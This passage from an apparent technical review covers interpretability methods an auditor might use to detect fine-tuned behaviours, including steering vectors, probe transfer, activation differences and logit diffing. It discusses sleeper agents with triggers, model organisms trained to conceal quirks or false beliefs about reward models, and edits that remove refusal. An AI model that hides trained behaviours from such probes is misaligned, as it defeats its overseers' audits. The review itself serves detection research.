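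The failure of the added vectors is harder to interpret because Radevski and colleagues report single-requirement accuracy for instructions and artificial words but not for steering vectors. If each vector alone worked on only 13% of replies, and the successes were independent, both would work together on about 1.6%. The vectors could therefore have failed without interfering with each other.

Radevski and colleagues may also have used unsuitable settings. They added every vector at layer 10 and multiplied each one by 3, a value they chose on a small set of single-requirement tests. Their formula doesn't rescale the vectors to a common length, so the same multiplier can steer the model much more strongly towards one behaviour than another. Kang and colleagues found that language vectors grew much longer than conciseness vectors in later layers. They also had to use strengths of 10 to 80 in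 Qwen but only 1 to 8 in Llama, even after rescaling every vector to length 1.

A shared layer can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used one. The type of behaviour probably matters too. Nervousness comes in degrees, but a reply must fall within a fixed range to have between 50 and 70 words, and nothing stops a constant push towards brevity from taking it below 50. The vectors also produced broken text, so their combined push may have been too strong.

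In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues abandon addition for a different reason. They argue that behaviours interfere and that linear methods wrongly assume their effects add in activation space. They instead train one nonlinear classifier to recognise several behaviours from activations, then move each activation in the direction that most increases the classifier's scores for the desired behaviours. That direction depends on the current activation, so steering the model towards terseness can change the direction that steers it towards flattery.

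### What overlap does to the strength required

Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about adding two trait vectors. They add the first vector v₁ at full strength and the second, v₂, at strength λ:

h + v₁ + λv₂

Let a be the cosine between the two vectors. The theorem rests on four assumptions. The two described earlier are that a trait's score responds almost linearly to small shifts, and that training a trait into a model amplifies that trait's direction, apart from a remainder of relative size β. The other two are that each vector alone brings its trait within ε of the maximum score, and that a stronger average push towards a trait never weakens the trait.

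If a is zero or positive, both traits come close to their maximum whenever

λ ≥ 1 − a + Cβ

for some constant C. The remaining shortfall in the first trait is at most of order ε + |λ|β, and in the second at most of order ε + β. If a is negative, no value of λ brings both traits close to the maximum.

The reason is easiest to see with two vectors of length 1 and no remainder. The first vector already pushes by a in the second's direction, so the second only has to add 1 − a. The second vector also adds λa to the push in the first direction, which strengthens that push if a is positive and weakens it if a is negative.

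| Cosine | Required λ | Resulting push in first direction | Equal strengths that push by 1 in both directions | Squared length of that equal-strength sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The conflict between opposed traits arises partly because the theorem keeps the first vector at strength 1. If the auditor can raise both strengths to 1/(1 + a), she gets a push of exactly 1 in each direction. But the total shift is then longer, with squared length 2/(1 + a), and the possible error in the linear approximation grows in proportion to that squared length. At a cosine of −0.9, both strengths would have to be 10 and the squared length would be 20, so the approximation might no longer hold.

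The theorem predicts that positive overlap makes two traits easier to combine. Kang and colleagues saw a hint of the reverse, since the pair with a slight positive overlap, language and conciseness, had the less consistent results. Too much steering might explain this. When two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are both added at full strength, the total push along each is 1.5 instead of 1. Ma and colleagues assume this excess does no harm, but Kang and colleagues found that stronger steering wasn't reliably better. Ma and colleagues' experiments measure how stable trait scores are when the questions change, not what happens when two vectors are added.

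Any overlap between vectors is a problem for a probe, because the probe may then misclassify one behaviour as another. This includes the positive overlap that reduces the strength required for steering.

Feng and colleagues call the *PERSONA* vectors approximately orthogonal, but the cosine similarity is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". It is 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless", so if those two vectors are equally long, adding the nervous vector moves an activation 60% as far in the careless direction as adding the careless vector does. Yet the nervous vector raised the carelessness of the replies by only 7.7 points, compared with 81.0 for the careless vector. A probe that reads the careless direction could therefore indicate strong carelessness when the replies show little of it.

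### From steering to fine-tuning

A steering vector adds the same shift for every input, whereas the shift from fine-tuning varies. If fine-tuning amplifies the trait direction, as Ma and colleagues assume, and adds 1.5 times what is already there, an activation with 2 units of the flattery direction gains 3, one with none gains nothing, and one with −1 loses another 1.5. A steering vector of length 3 in that direction would add 3 in all three cases. If the auditor fitted her probe on a steered copy, the probe might depend on a signal that a fine-tuned model doesn't produce on neutral prompts.

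This dependence on the input also creates interactions that constant vectors don't have. Suppose flattery training amplifies the flattery direction μ_F at one layer, and terseness training amplifies the terseness direction μ_T at the next. If the multipliers are c_F and c_T, and we ignore everything else the layers do, the interaction term is

c_F c_T (h · μ_F)(μ_F · μ_T) μ_T

Flattery training increases the activation's component along μ_T, which terseness training then amplifies. If both multipliers are 1, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, and the original activation contains 2 units of the flattery direction, the extra shift has length 1. Adding a constant vector at each of the two layers would produce no interaction there, whatever the cosine between the vectors.

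Fine-tuning can also change the weights of the layers that process these shifts. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so steering experiments can't detect the products of two weight changes described earlier. They test only how the original model's later layers respond to a sum of shifts.

The evidence is also limited because researchers can choose how strongly to apply each steering vector. Kang and colleagues tried twenty settings for each vector before combining any. Their success shows that compatible settings exist for some behaviours, but training set the size and direction of the shifts in the company's model, so the auditor can't reduce the terseness shift to make her flattery probe work.

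Fine-tuned changes can combine well even when steering vectors for the same behaviours don't. In Radevski and colleagues' experiment, merged LoRA changes met both requirements in 81.5% of replies to familiar pairs, compared with 1.6% for added steering vectors. The size of this gap may depend on the settings used.

Kang, Feng, Radevski and their colleagues all judge success by the model's replies, which can be a poor guide to what a probe would measure. If two perpendicular vectors are added at layer 10, a probe aligned with either one can still measure that vector's full contribution there, even if later layers turn the sum into nonsense. The replies can also change only modestly while the activations shift a lot along a direction that a probe might use, as happened with the nervous and careless vectors.

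The auditor could use steering to test her probe without any further training. She would run the original model on the same text with no vector, with each vector alone and with both, then compute the interaction term in her probe's score several layers after the last injection. This would show whether the later layers create interactions in the direction she reads. A large interaction would suggest that fine-tuned changes that cause similar shifts might also interact. If the interaction were small, she would still need fine-tuned copies to measure any interaction that the weight changes add.

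## Probes carried across further training

A developer who turns a base model into a chat model changes its style, refusals and skills all at once. A researcher can test how these changes together affect a probe by fitting it on the base model and applying it unchanged to the chat model, without training special copies. The test measures only the total disturbance, so an auditor can't use it to identify which change caused an error. But it is closer to the auditor's problem than adding two steering vectors is, because the changes come from real training.

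### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos ran this test with a probe for harmful requests. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both kinds use the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. The probe reads the activations at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. The XSTest evaluation always tested it on types of prompt left out of its training.

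Each base model has two successors. DeepSeek made one by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The base model's developer made the other, an ordinary chat model. A model's safety direction runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones. In the table, rotation is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. The last column gives results on OR-Bench, a separate set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts.

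| Base model | Successor | Rotation | XSTest AUC, base → successor | AUC of a new probe | Change in OR-Bench AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 → 0.875 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 → 0.872 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 → 0.897 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 → 0.925 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
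| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 → 0.903 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 → 0.926 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 → 0.942 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 → 0.938 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

On OR-Bench, the unchanged probe's AUC moved by −0.015 to +0.053. The changes on XSTest were smaller and had no clear relation to the angle of rotation. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

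The old probe's score slightly overstates how well it transferred, because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts more clearly than the base models do, which raises the score. On XSTest, the old probe's AUC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of a new probe trained on the same successor. These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap.

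Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary run, their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so a probe carried over from the base model could hardly have failed on them.

### Why the rotation cost so little

A rotation of 35° should reduce a probe's performance only modestly. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation d′, which is 0.82 at 35°. If a new probe would reach a d′ of 2, the old one would reach 1.64, and the AUC would fall from 0.92 to 0.88.

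In the distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe found, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation went into directions the probe doesn't read, and outlines one such direction, along which the prompts barely vary.

A small calculation shows why that would help. Suppose the class averages are 10 apart, and the prompts within each class have a spread of 5 along the same line and almost none in a second direction. The separation d′ is 10/5 = 2. Rotating the whole pattern by 35° into the second direction leaves the averages only 8.2 apart along the old probe, but it also shrinks the spread to 4.1, so d′ is still 2. If the spread had been 5 in both directions, it would have stayed at 5 and d′ would have fallen to about 1.6.

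This explanation is exploratory. It rests on four distilled models, and among the chat models the share kept was above the prediction in two and below it in two. If the auditor's probe scores shrink by 18% along with everything else, her margin also shrinks, which the AUC does not show, and a smaller disturbance can change the probe's classification.

### How much of it is wording

To help judge whether the probe detects harm, Tsatsos tested how well classifiers perform when they see only the text. The best one, which counts short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base-model probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes' lead was smaller. The Llama probe scored 0.669, and its uncertainty interval overlapped with the text classifier's.

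At a threshold of zero, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. In the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts, although the AUC had hardly changed, much as in Shire and Kim's study. A threshold can also fail without any update to the model. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts in the same base models.

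So the probe partly detects whether a prompt looks harmful. A prompt's wording is the same for every model, so a probe that relies on wording should survive further training fairly easily. Its success is weaker evidence that probes for subtler properties would also survive.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked base models about the attributes of various entities and trained probes to predict the answers from the models' activations. They then applied the probes to the instruction-tuned versions, which had learned to refuse the same questions, and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when a jailbreak prompt got around the refusal. They conclude that instruction tuning doesn't erase the information that the base-model probes read. They measured the correlation between predictions and answers, which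 doesn't change if further training shifts every prediction by the same amount.

### Reading the text and reading the answer

Tsatsos's probe uses activations from the last tokens of a bare prompt. In a chat, a probe can be applied either where the model processes a text or some tokens later, where it forms its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared these two positions in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Laubrock trained authorship probes at every layer of one version, tested them on the other, and measured how much separation (d′) they lost relative to probes trained on the tested version.

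Probes that read the text itself lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Many of them scored close to perfect in both versions of the model, so a small loss wouldn't show. Short chat messages were hard enough for a loss to show, and the largest loss on them was 0.16.

At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss in d′ grew with depth. For authorship, it averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the layers. A loss of 1.9 is serious because it would take a probe from a d′ of 3 to 1.1, and from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.78. In four of the six model families, newly trained probes also did worse at this position after post-training, so some of the information itself had become harder to read.

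Swapping activations between versions of a model supports the same conclusion. In Apertus 1.5 8B, the d′ of the model's own answers about textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning. When Laubrock copied the base model's layer 16 activations into the fine-tuned model at only the question and answer cue, d′ rose back to 0.41. Copying the activations of the text had no such effect. In this model's lower layers, though, the text activations also carried part of the change.

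These probes were only partly frozen, because Laubrock rescaled each version's activations with that version's own mean and spread before applying the probe. This removes any shift common to all the texts, which is reasonable for sorting texts but would remove the signal the auditor needs. If she subtracted each model's own average activation, her probe's average score would always equal its offset b, whether or not the model flatters.

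### Adding a small change to a fixed background

Laubrock also ran a training experiment to isolate one change from the others. Every run started from the base version of OLMo 2 7B and used the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs added about 2,000 judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text, with labels that were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal texts are AI-written. The table shows how much separation the probes lost between the base and fine-tuned models, measured at the last position in the top third of the layers.

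| Added judgements | Loss on newspaper texts (d′) | Loss on textbook summaries (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Correct labels | 2.09 | 1.19 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Random labels | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The added judgements made up less than a tenth of the examples, but with correct labels they lowered the probe's score far more than the 20,000 conversations did. Random labels barely changed the model's answers on these texts but still lowered the probe's score a lot, so unchanged behaviour doesn't guarantee that a probe still works. At the text positions, the score fell by at most 0.02 in all runs but one, where it fell by 0.15.

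Laubrock's experiment doesn't settle whether fine-tuning damages a probe more when it concerns the property the probe reads. Laubrock also trained a version on judgements about a text's topic but doesn't report how well the probe transferred to it, so training on any judgement in this format might have had a similar effect. Shire and Kim's measurements do suggest that the property matters, since safety data moved their harmfulness probe much further than general instructions did.

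The auditor therefore faces a trade-off in choosing which tokens to probe. Probes on the user's message hold up better after further training, but flattery may be clearest where the model writes its reply, and post-training reorganised the activations most there. The earlier tokens may still be worth trying, because fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves traces even in the first few tokens of unrelated text.

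### A truth probe in models with false beliefs

Model organisms are easier to study closely, because the experimenter knows what each training stage added. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic documents that describe a model with a quirk, such as promoting itself or hard-coding answers to software tests. The documents mention invented companies and AI systems, which the model learns to treat as real.

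They installed each quirk in two ways. One was to train the post-trained model on the documents directly. The other, which they call grafting, trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting weight change Δ to the post-trained model:

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

A grafted model is the base model plus two task vectors, one from training on the documents and one from all of post-training. Some models were then trained to conceal the quirk, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO, a form of preference training.

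To check for damage, Nutter and colleagues fitted a probe for truth on the unmodified post-trained model, using 1,600 true and false statements, and applied it unchanged to every organism. The table gives the probe's AUC on general statements, such as translations and facts about cities, and on statements about whether people, places and companies exist. All figures are averages over four quirks.

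| Model | Qwen, general | Qwen, existence | Llama, general | Llama, existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.978 | 0.844 | 0.982 | 0.843 |
| Grafted | 0.949 | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.829 |
| Trained directly | 0.899 | 0.649 | 0.939 | 0.819 |
| Grafted, then KTO | 0.952 | 0.831 | 0.972 | 0.833 |
| Trained directly, then KTO | 0.913 | 0.751 | 0.944 | 0.804 |
| Grafted, then supervised | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.957 | 0.827 |
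| Trained directly, then supervised | 0.949 | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.817 |

The probe held up fairly well on general statements but poorly on statements about existence in Qwen. The second result is hard to interpret because the documents distorted the models' beliefs. When asked directly, the unmodified Qwen gave made-up entities about a 6% chance of being real, while the directly trained versions gave them about 60%. A probe that separates real from invented things less well in such a model might be correctly reflecting what the model now believes.

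The details fit that explanation only partly. In the models' answers, real entities still scored about 91%, and the scores of invented ones rose towards that level. In the probe's readings, real entities fell from 76% to 60%, and invented ones rose only from 45% to 50%. Something besides the changed belief therefore probably affected the probe's readings. An auditor whose probe no longer detects a behaviour after further training would likewise need to determine whether the behaviour has gone or the probe has stopped working.

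More training didn't always make the probe worse. Its AUC for existence in Qwen fell from 0.844 in the unmodified model to 0.649 after direct training on the documents, then rose to 0.907 after supervised concealment training. Disturbances can evidently cancel, so the auditor can't judge her probe's reliability from the number of training stages alone.

In Qwen, grafting disturbed the probe less than direct training did, even though both installed the belief in the invented entities about equally. But the grafted models also showed the quirks less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 100, grafted Llama models scored 42.5 and directly trained ones 74.6, compared with 27.2 for the unmodified model. The probe may therefore have been disturbed less because the quirks were weaker, not because the weight changes were added.

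In one of their tests, a task vector that was large enough in one checkpoint did almost nothing in the next. They fine-tuned Qwen on bad medical advice, which normally produces emergent misalignment. Direct training made 15.0% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Adding the weight change from the base model at normal strength made only 0.13% misaligned, and tripling the strength raised this to 15.8%. If the company trained its model to flatter at a different stage from the one the auditor copied, the shift in its activations could be quite different in size from the one she fitted her probe to.

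### When the behaviour returns but the edit stays

A developer can also write a steering direction into the weights. Given a direction d of length 1, the edit

W′ = W − d dᵀW

stops a matrix from writing anything along d. If the developer applies it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the direction disappears from the activations. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used this edit, in full or in part, to remove refusal from five chat models. In separate copies they strengthened a direction for brevity. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data and measured what was left.

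| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After the edit and supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
| After the edit and reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored most of the refusals, though only about 0.1% of its examples contained one. Reinforcement learning restored almost none, but the two runs used different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training methods. Glass and colleagues think the result depends on how strongly the training data conflict with the edit, but they didn't test this by varying the share of refusals.

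In each of the 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and the models that recovered their behaviour hadn't recovered noticeably more of the original weights along d than the others. Fine-tuning changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but the new pattern was almost perpendicular to the one the edit had removed. Similarly, in Nadaf's experiment, training produced misalignment even though a filter kept certain directions out of the weight updates.

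Someone who checked the weights for the edit would find it and conclude that the model no longer refuses, when it refuses 61% of harmful requests. It's less clear whether a probe along d would detect this refusal. The probe would miss it if refusal came back through other directions. But even a small weight change can produce a strong signal along d if it lines up with the layer's inputs on harmful prompts, and then the probe would work again. Glass and colleagues expect that d no longer controls the recovered behaviour, but this remains a hypothesis because they neither steered the models along d again nor measured the activations there.

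The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the company had strengthened a flattery direction in the weights and later trained the model to give blunt feedback. The edit might survive, and a probe tied to it could give a positive result for flattery even though the model no longer flattered users. The auditor should decide in advance whether she wants to know if a model was changed or if it still shows the resulting behavior, because further training can remove the behavior.

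### Old concepts and new behaviours

Most of these probes detect something the model already represented before the later training, such as harm, truth or authorship. So do the probes for harmful prompts in Shire and Kim's study and those for refusal and personal information in Duan's. The auditor's probe detects a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, and there are reasons to expect further training to degrade it more.

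A model learns a concept like harm from an enormous amount of pretraining text, and many of its later computations probably depend on that concept. Scrambling it would make the model worse at many tasks, so further training should tend to preserve it. A shift learned from a few thousand flattering replies may not be protected in this way. In Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's small models, a second training stage could erase almost everything the model had learned in the first.

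The transfer results also provide little evidence about the auditor's threshold, because they mostly come from comparing prompts within one model, but she needs to judge the model as a whole.

The distinction is less sharp if fine-tuning builds new behaviours out of old concepts. In Laubrock's training experiment, for example, models trained on correctly labelled news texts also judged 300 chat messages, and their answers correlated at 0.68 with the scores of an authorship probe fitted on news in the base model. After training with random labels, the correlation was only 0.04. The new behaviour apparently relied on a direction that the base model already had, even on chat messages, where the cues from news point to the wrong answer and the models did worse than chance.

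If flattery training similarly reuses an existing direction for agreeing with people, a probe along that direction might still work after further training. But it would also respond to any other training that uses the direction, such as training for warmth. The auditor also cannot assume that training will reuse an existing direction. Tsatsos cites 2026 work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that some post-training methods give a model a distinct mechanism for refusal.

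The most encouraging result for introduced behaviours comes from sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then act harmfully. As Tsatsos recounts, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2024 that the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts gave a direction that detected the trigger. Such directions worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not across base models. An auditor could therefore hope that a probe from her own copy would work on the company's. But this probe, too, sorted inputs within a model, and the researchers compared models with different hidden goals, not one model as it accumulated other changes.

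None of these studies keeps a probe for an introduced behaviour fixed while varying how many other changes are present. Nutter and colleagues come close by adding a second training stage, but they probe for truth, which the base model already represented, and they leave combining several document-trained changes to future work. Laubrock keeps the background fixed and varies one addition, but also probes for something the base model already represented.

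The missing experiment would keep the flattery data and the probe fixed and train models with, say, 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 other changes. Each model would need a control with the same other changes but no flattery training. The experimenter would also have to test different sets of changes at each number, since one change closely related to flattery, such as warmth, could reduce the probe's accuracy more than ten unrelated ones.

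## Separating several unknown changes in one model

So far, the auditor has known what she was looking for and only had to check whether a frozen probe would still work. Now suppose she has the original model and the company's model but doesn't know what the company trained it to do. She can subtract one model's activations from the other's, but then she has to work out how many changes the difference contains and what each one is.

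### One sum with many possible parts

She might begin by averaging the activation shift over many texts. If the company made n changes, the average is

d = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ + e

where each m is the common shift from one change and e is the average interaction term. She can measure d but none of the terms on the right.

Suppose there is no interaction, the activations have two entries, and d is (4.5, 3). Two changes with shifts of (3, 0) and (1.5, 3) would give this average. So would (4.5, 0) and (0, 3), a single change of (4.5, 3), or two large changes that mostly cancel, such as (104.5, 3) and (−100, 0). Adding any vector to one part and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged. With 4,096 entries, 4,096 numbers remain undetermined even if the number of changes is known to be two. Averaging over more texts makes d more precise but doesn't rule out any of these splits.

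### What narrows the choice

The shifts on individual prompts contain more information than their average if the changes vary in strength from prompt to prompt. In this example, flattery shifts activations by (3, 0) per unit of strength, and terseness shifts them by (1, 2).

| Prompt | Flattery strength | Terseness strength | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's poem | 2 | 2 | (8, 4) |
| A factual question | 0 | 1 | (1, 2) |
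| Average | 1 | 1.5 | (4.5, 3) |

The two shifts point in different directions, so there must be at least two components. With real activations, she could collect thousands of shifts and count the independent directions they span. But this count can be too low or too high. If flattery and terseness always rose and fell together, every shift would lie along one line and she would find only one component. An interaction that grows with the product of the two strengths could look like a third change.

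Even if she counts the changes correctly, she can't determine their directions from the shifts alone, because any two different directions in the same plane can reproduce all the shifts with suitable strengths. She needs a further assumption, such as that the factual question involves no flattery. She can then take the direction of terseness from that question's shift. She can't find the direction of flattery in the same way, because every prompt involves some terseness. She knows only that the flattery part of the poem's shift is (8 − b, 4 − 2b) for some unknown b.

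One way to choose b is to assume that each change is sparse, meaning it affects only a few entries. Setting b to 2 gives (6, 0), which is correct here. Setting b to 8 gives (0, −12), which is just as sparse but twice as long, so she would probably prefer (6, 0). If flattery training had changed both entries, though, the sparse answer would be wrong.

Known directions help most. If she has copies trained only for flattery and only for terseness, she can solve

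(4.5, 3) = a (3, 0) + b (1, 2)

and get the correct average strengths, a = 1 and b = 1.5, without looking at individual prompts. The danger is a change she hasn't thought of. If the company also trained for warmth, and this adds (1.5, 0), the average becomes (6, 3) and her estimate of flattery rises from 1 to 1.5. In a larger space, part of the warmth shift would probably lie outside the known directions and alert her, but she would still count the rest as flattery or terseness.

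### Sparse dictionaries

Researchers usually apply sparsity to learned directions rather than to single entries. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes training such dictionaries on activation differences to capture what fine-tuning introduced.

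A new feature might reflect unfamiliar text rather than changed weights. One method tries to distinguish the two by training a dictionary in stages. It starts with a dictionary for the original model and continues training it on that model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the final stage probably come from the fine-tuning. The auditor would need the company's fine-tuning data, and she would learn only that a feature came from the fine-tuning as a whole, not which of several changes produced it.

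A crosscoder is a related tool that learns one dictionary of features for two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the crosscoder's training objective favours shared features, because they reduce the error for both models. This makes differences harder to find, so the paper's version sets aside part of the dictionary in advance for features exclusive to one model.

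According to the review, researchers also doubt whether sparse decompositions faithfully represent what the model computes. The largest changes may not be the most important. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that the components that drove task performance were largely outside the layers whose representations changed most.

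### Reading the average without splitting it

The average shift can still be informative if one change dominates it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which steers the model with the average shift and also inserts the shift into a short prompt to see which tokens the model then predicts. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 predicted tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model.

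To test whether this helps an investigator, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of the 33 organisms had learned. Other agents could only question the original and fine-tuned models. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject.

| Agent's information | Questions allowed | Organisms graded 2 or more | Organisms graded 4 or more |
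|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Questions only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

In a test closer to the auditor's problem, the researchers took five organisms with false beliefs from each of two model families and compared them with the base model instead of the chat model. The difference therefore included all of the chat training as well as the false beliefs. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades didn't change significantly.

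However, the agent didn't separate two changes. Ordinary chat training leaves little or no trace that this method can read, so the agent could read almost nothing in the average except the narrow training. The narrow training also came last, and the experiment doesn't show how much of its dominance was due to coming last and how much to being narrow. If the company had made two equally narrow changes, the average would contain both, and the agent would have to guess which words came from the same change.

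### How mixed data hides a change

To measure how adding other data weakens the traces, the researchers kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text (ratios of 1:0.1 to 1:2). Even the smallest addition reduced the traces substantially. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. At 1:2, text steered with the average shift was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered text.

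The model doesn't necessarily learn less. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at 1:0.1 but the model absorbed the false facts less well, whereas Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost much less of what they had learned. If the traces come from overfitting to a single theme, ordinary text would teach the model to respond only to relevant prompts. The shift would then depend on the input instead of being common to all inputs, so averaging over unrelated text would no longer reveal it.

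Success on single-behaviour organisms is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work on a released model, where many kinds of data dilute each change. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. This advice also applies to the auditor's flattery-only copy, because if she trained it on flattering dialogues alone, her probe may depend on a common shift that the company's varied training did not produce.

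### Splitting changes by context

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) draws on the variation between contexts that an average throws away. Its method uses logits rather than internal activations. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities.

They run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, they find the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, and they keep the tokens that appear most often across these lists. Averaging the logit differences instead gave noisy results or none at all.

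On Qwen3 1.7B models with false beliefs about cakes, this method found more relevant tokens than the older Activation Difference Lens at every ratio from no added web text to 1:2. Agents that received its tokens also got higher grades. But the comparison covered only one model and one subject, and used a version of the Activation Difference Lens that reads the average shift through the model's output layer. In its developers' own tests, that version was weaker than the one that inserts the shift into a prompt.

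A single list of tokens still mixes all the changes together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the logit differences in a table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and set everything except the largest increases to zero. They then approximate the table as a product:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, which gives a weight to every token, and W records how strongly each topic appears in each context. Neither W nor H may have negative entries. This rules out large components that cancel, like the (104.5, 3) and (−100, 0) above, but doesn't generally guarantee a unique solution. The method also assumes that different changes vary in strength between contexts. Kocher and colleagues point out that if every context had the same set of most-boosted tokens, a table recording just those sets would need only one topic, however many changes had produced it.

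They tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, and they asked for five topics.

| Topic | Main content | "Cake" among the ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional baking, in English and Chinese | Yes |
| 2 | Code and scripts | Yes |
| 3 | Fragments in capital letters, as in document headings | Yes |
| 4 | Lower-case word endings | Yes |

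The fifth topic contained miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalisation. Baking and code did separate, but "Cake" also appeared in the code topic and at least two others. In a related model trained only on the cake facts, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts. This may explain the overlap, because a token that rises in almost every context gives the factorisation little variation to use in assigning it to one topic.

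Three of the five topics reflected the form of the documents or the tokens rather than either subject. The researchers could recognise the two that matched the subjects because they knew what they had taught the model. An auditor without that knowledge might report five changes, or choose a different number of topics and get a different division. The result also comes from a single model, and Kocher and colleagues give no overall measure of how well the topics separated.

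### A model with 52 false beliefs

Their largest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Two of these beliefs were that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and that they penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs.

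"Chocolate", "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements were among the tokens that rose most often. Kocher and colleagues matched these top tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, without asking the model about any of them. The tokens that rose also depended on the text used. Multilingual text raised colour words, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish, and mathematics problems raised "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

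A token identifies the subject of a belief but not its content. From "chocolate" alone, the auditor can't tell whether the model was trained to favour chocolate, avoid it or write about its history, so she would have to question the model further. Some matches are loose, such as "math" for the belief that reward models favour statements that mathematics can be difficult. There is also no estimate of how many matches would arise by chance.

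The top two tokens were both forms of "AI", the theme that all 52 beliefs share. As with the personality vectors, the features that several changes share can be easier to see than their differences. The test doesn't show whether the missed beliefs interfered with one another or left weak traces. Finding out would require training a separate model on each belief and comparing its logits with the full model's.

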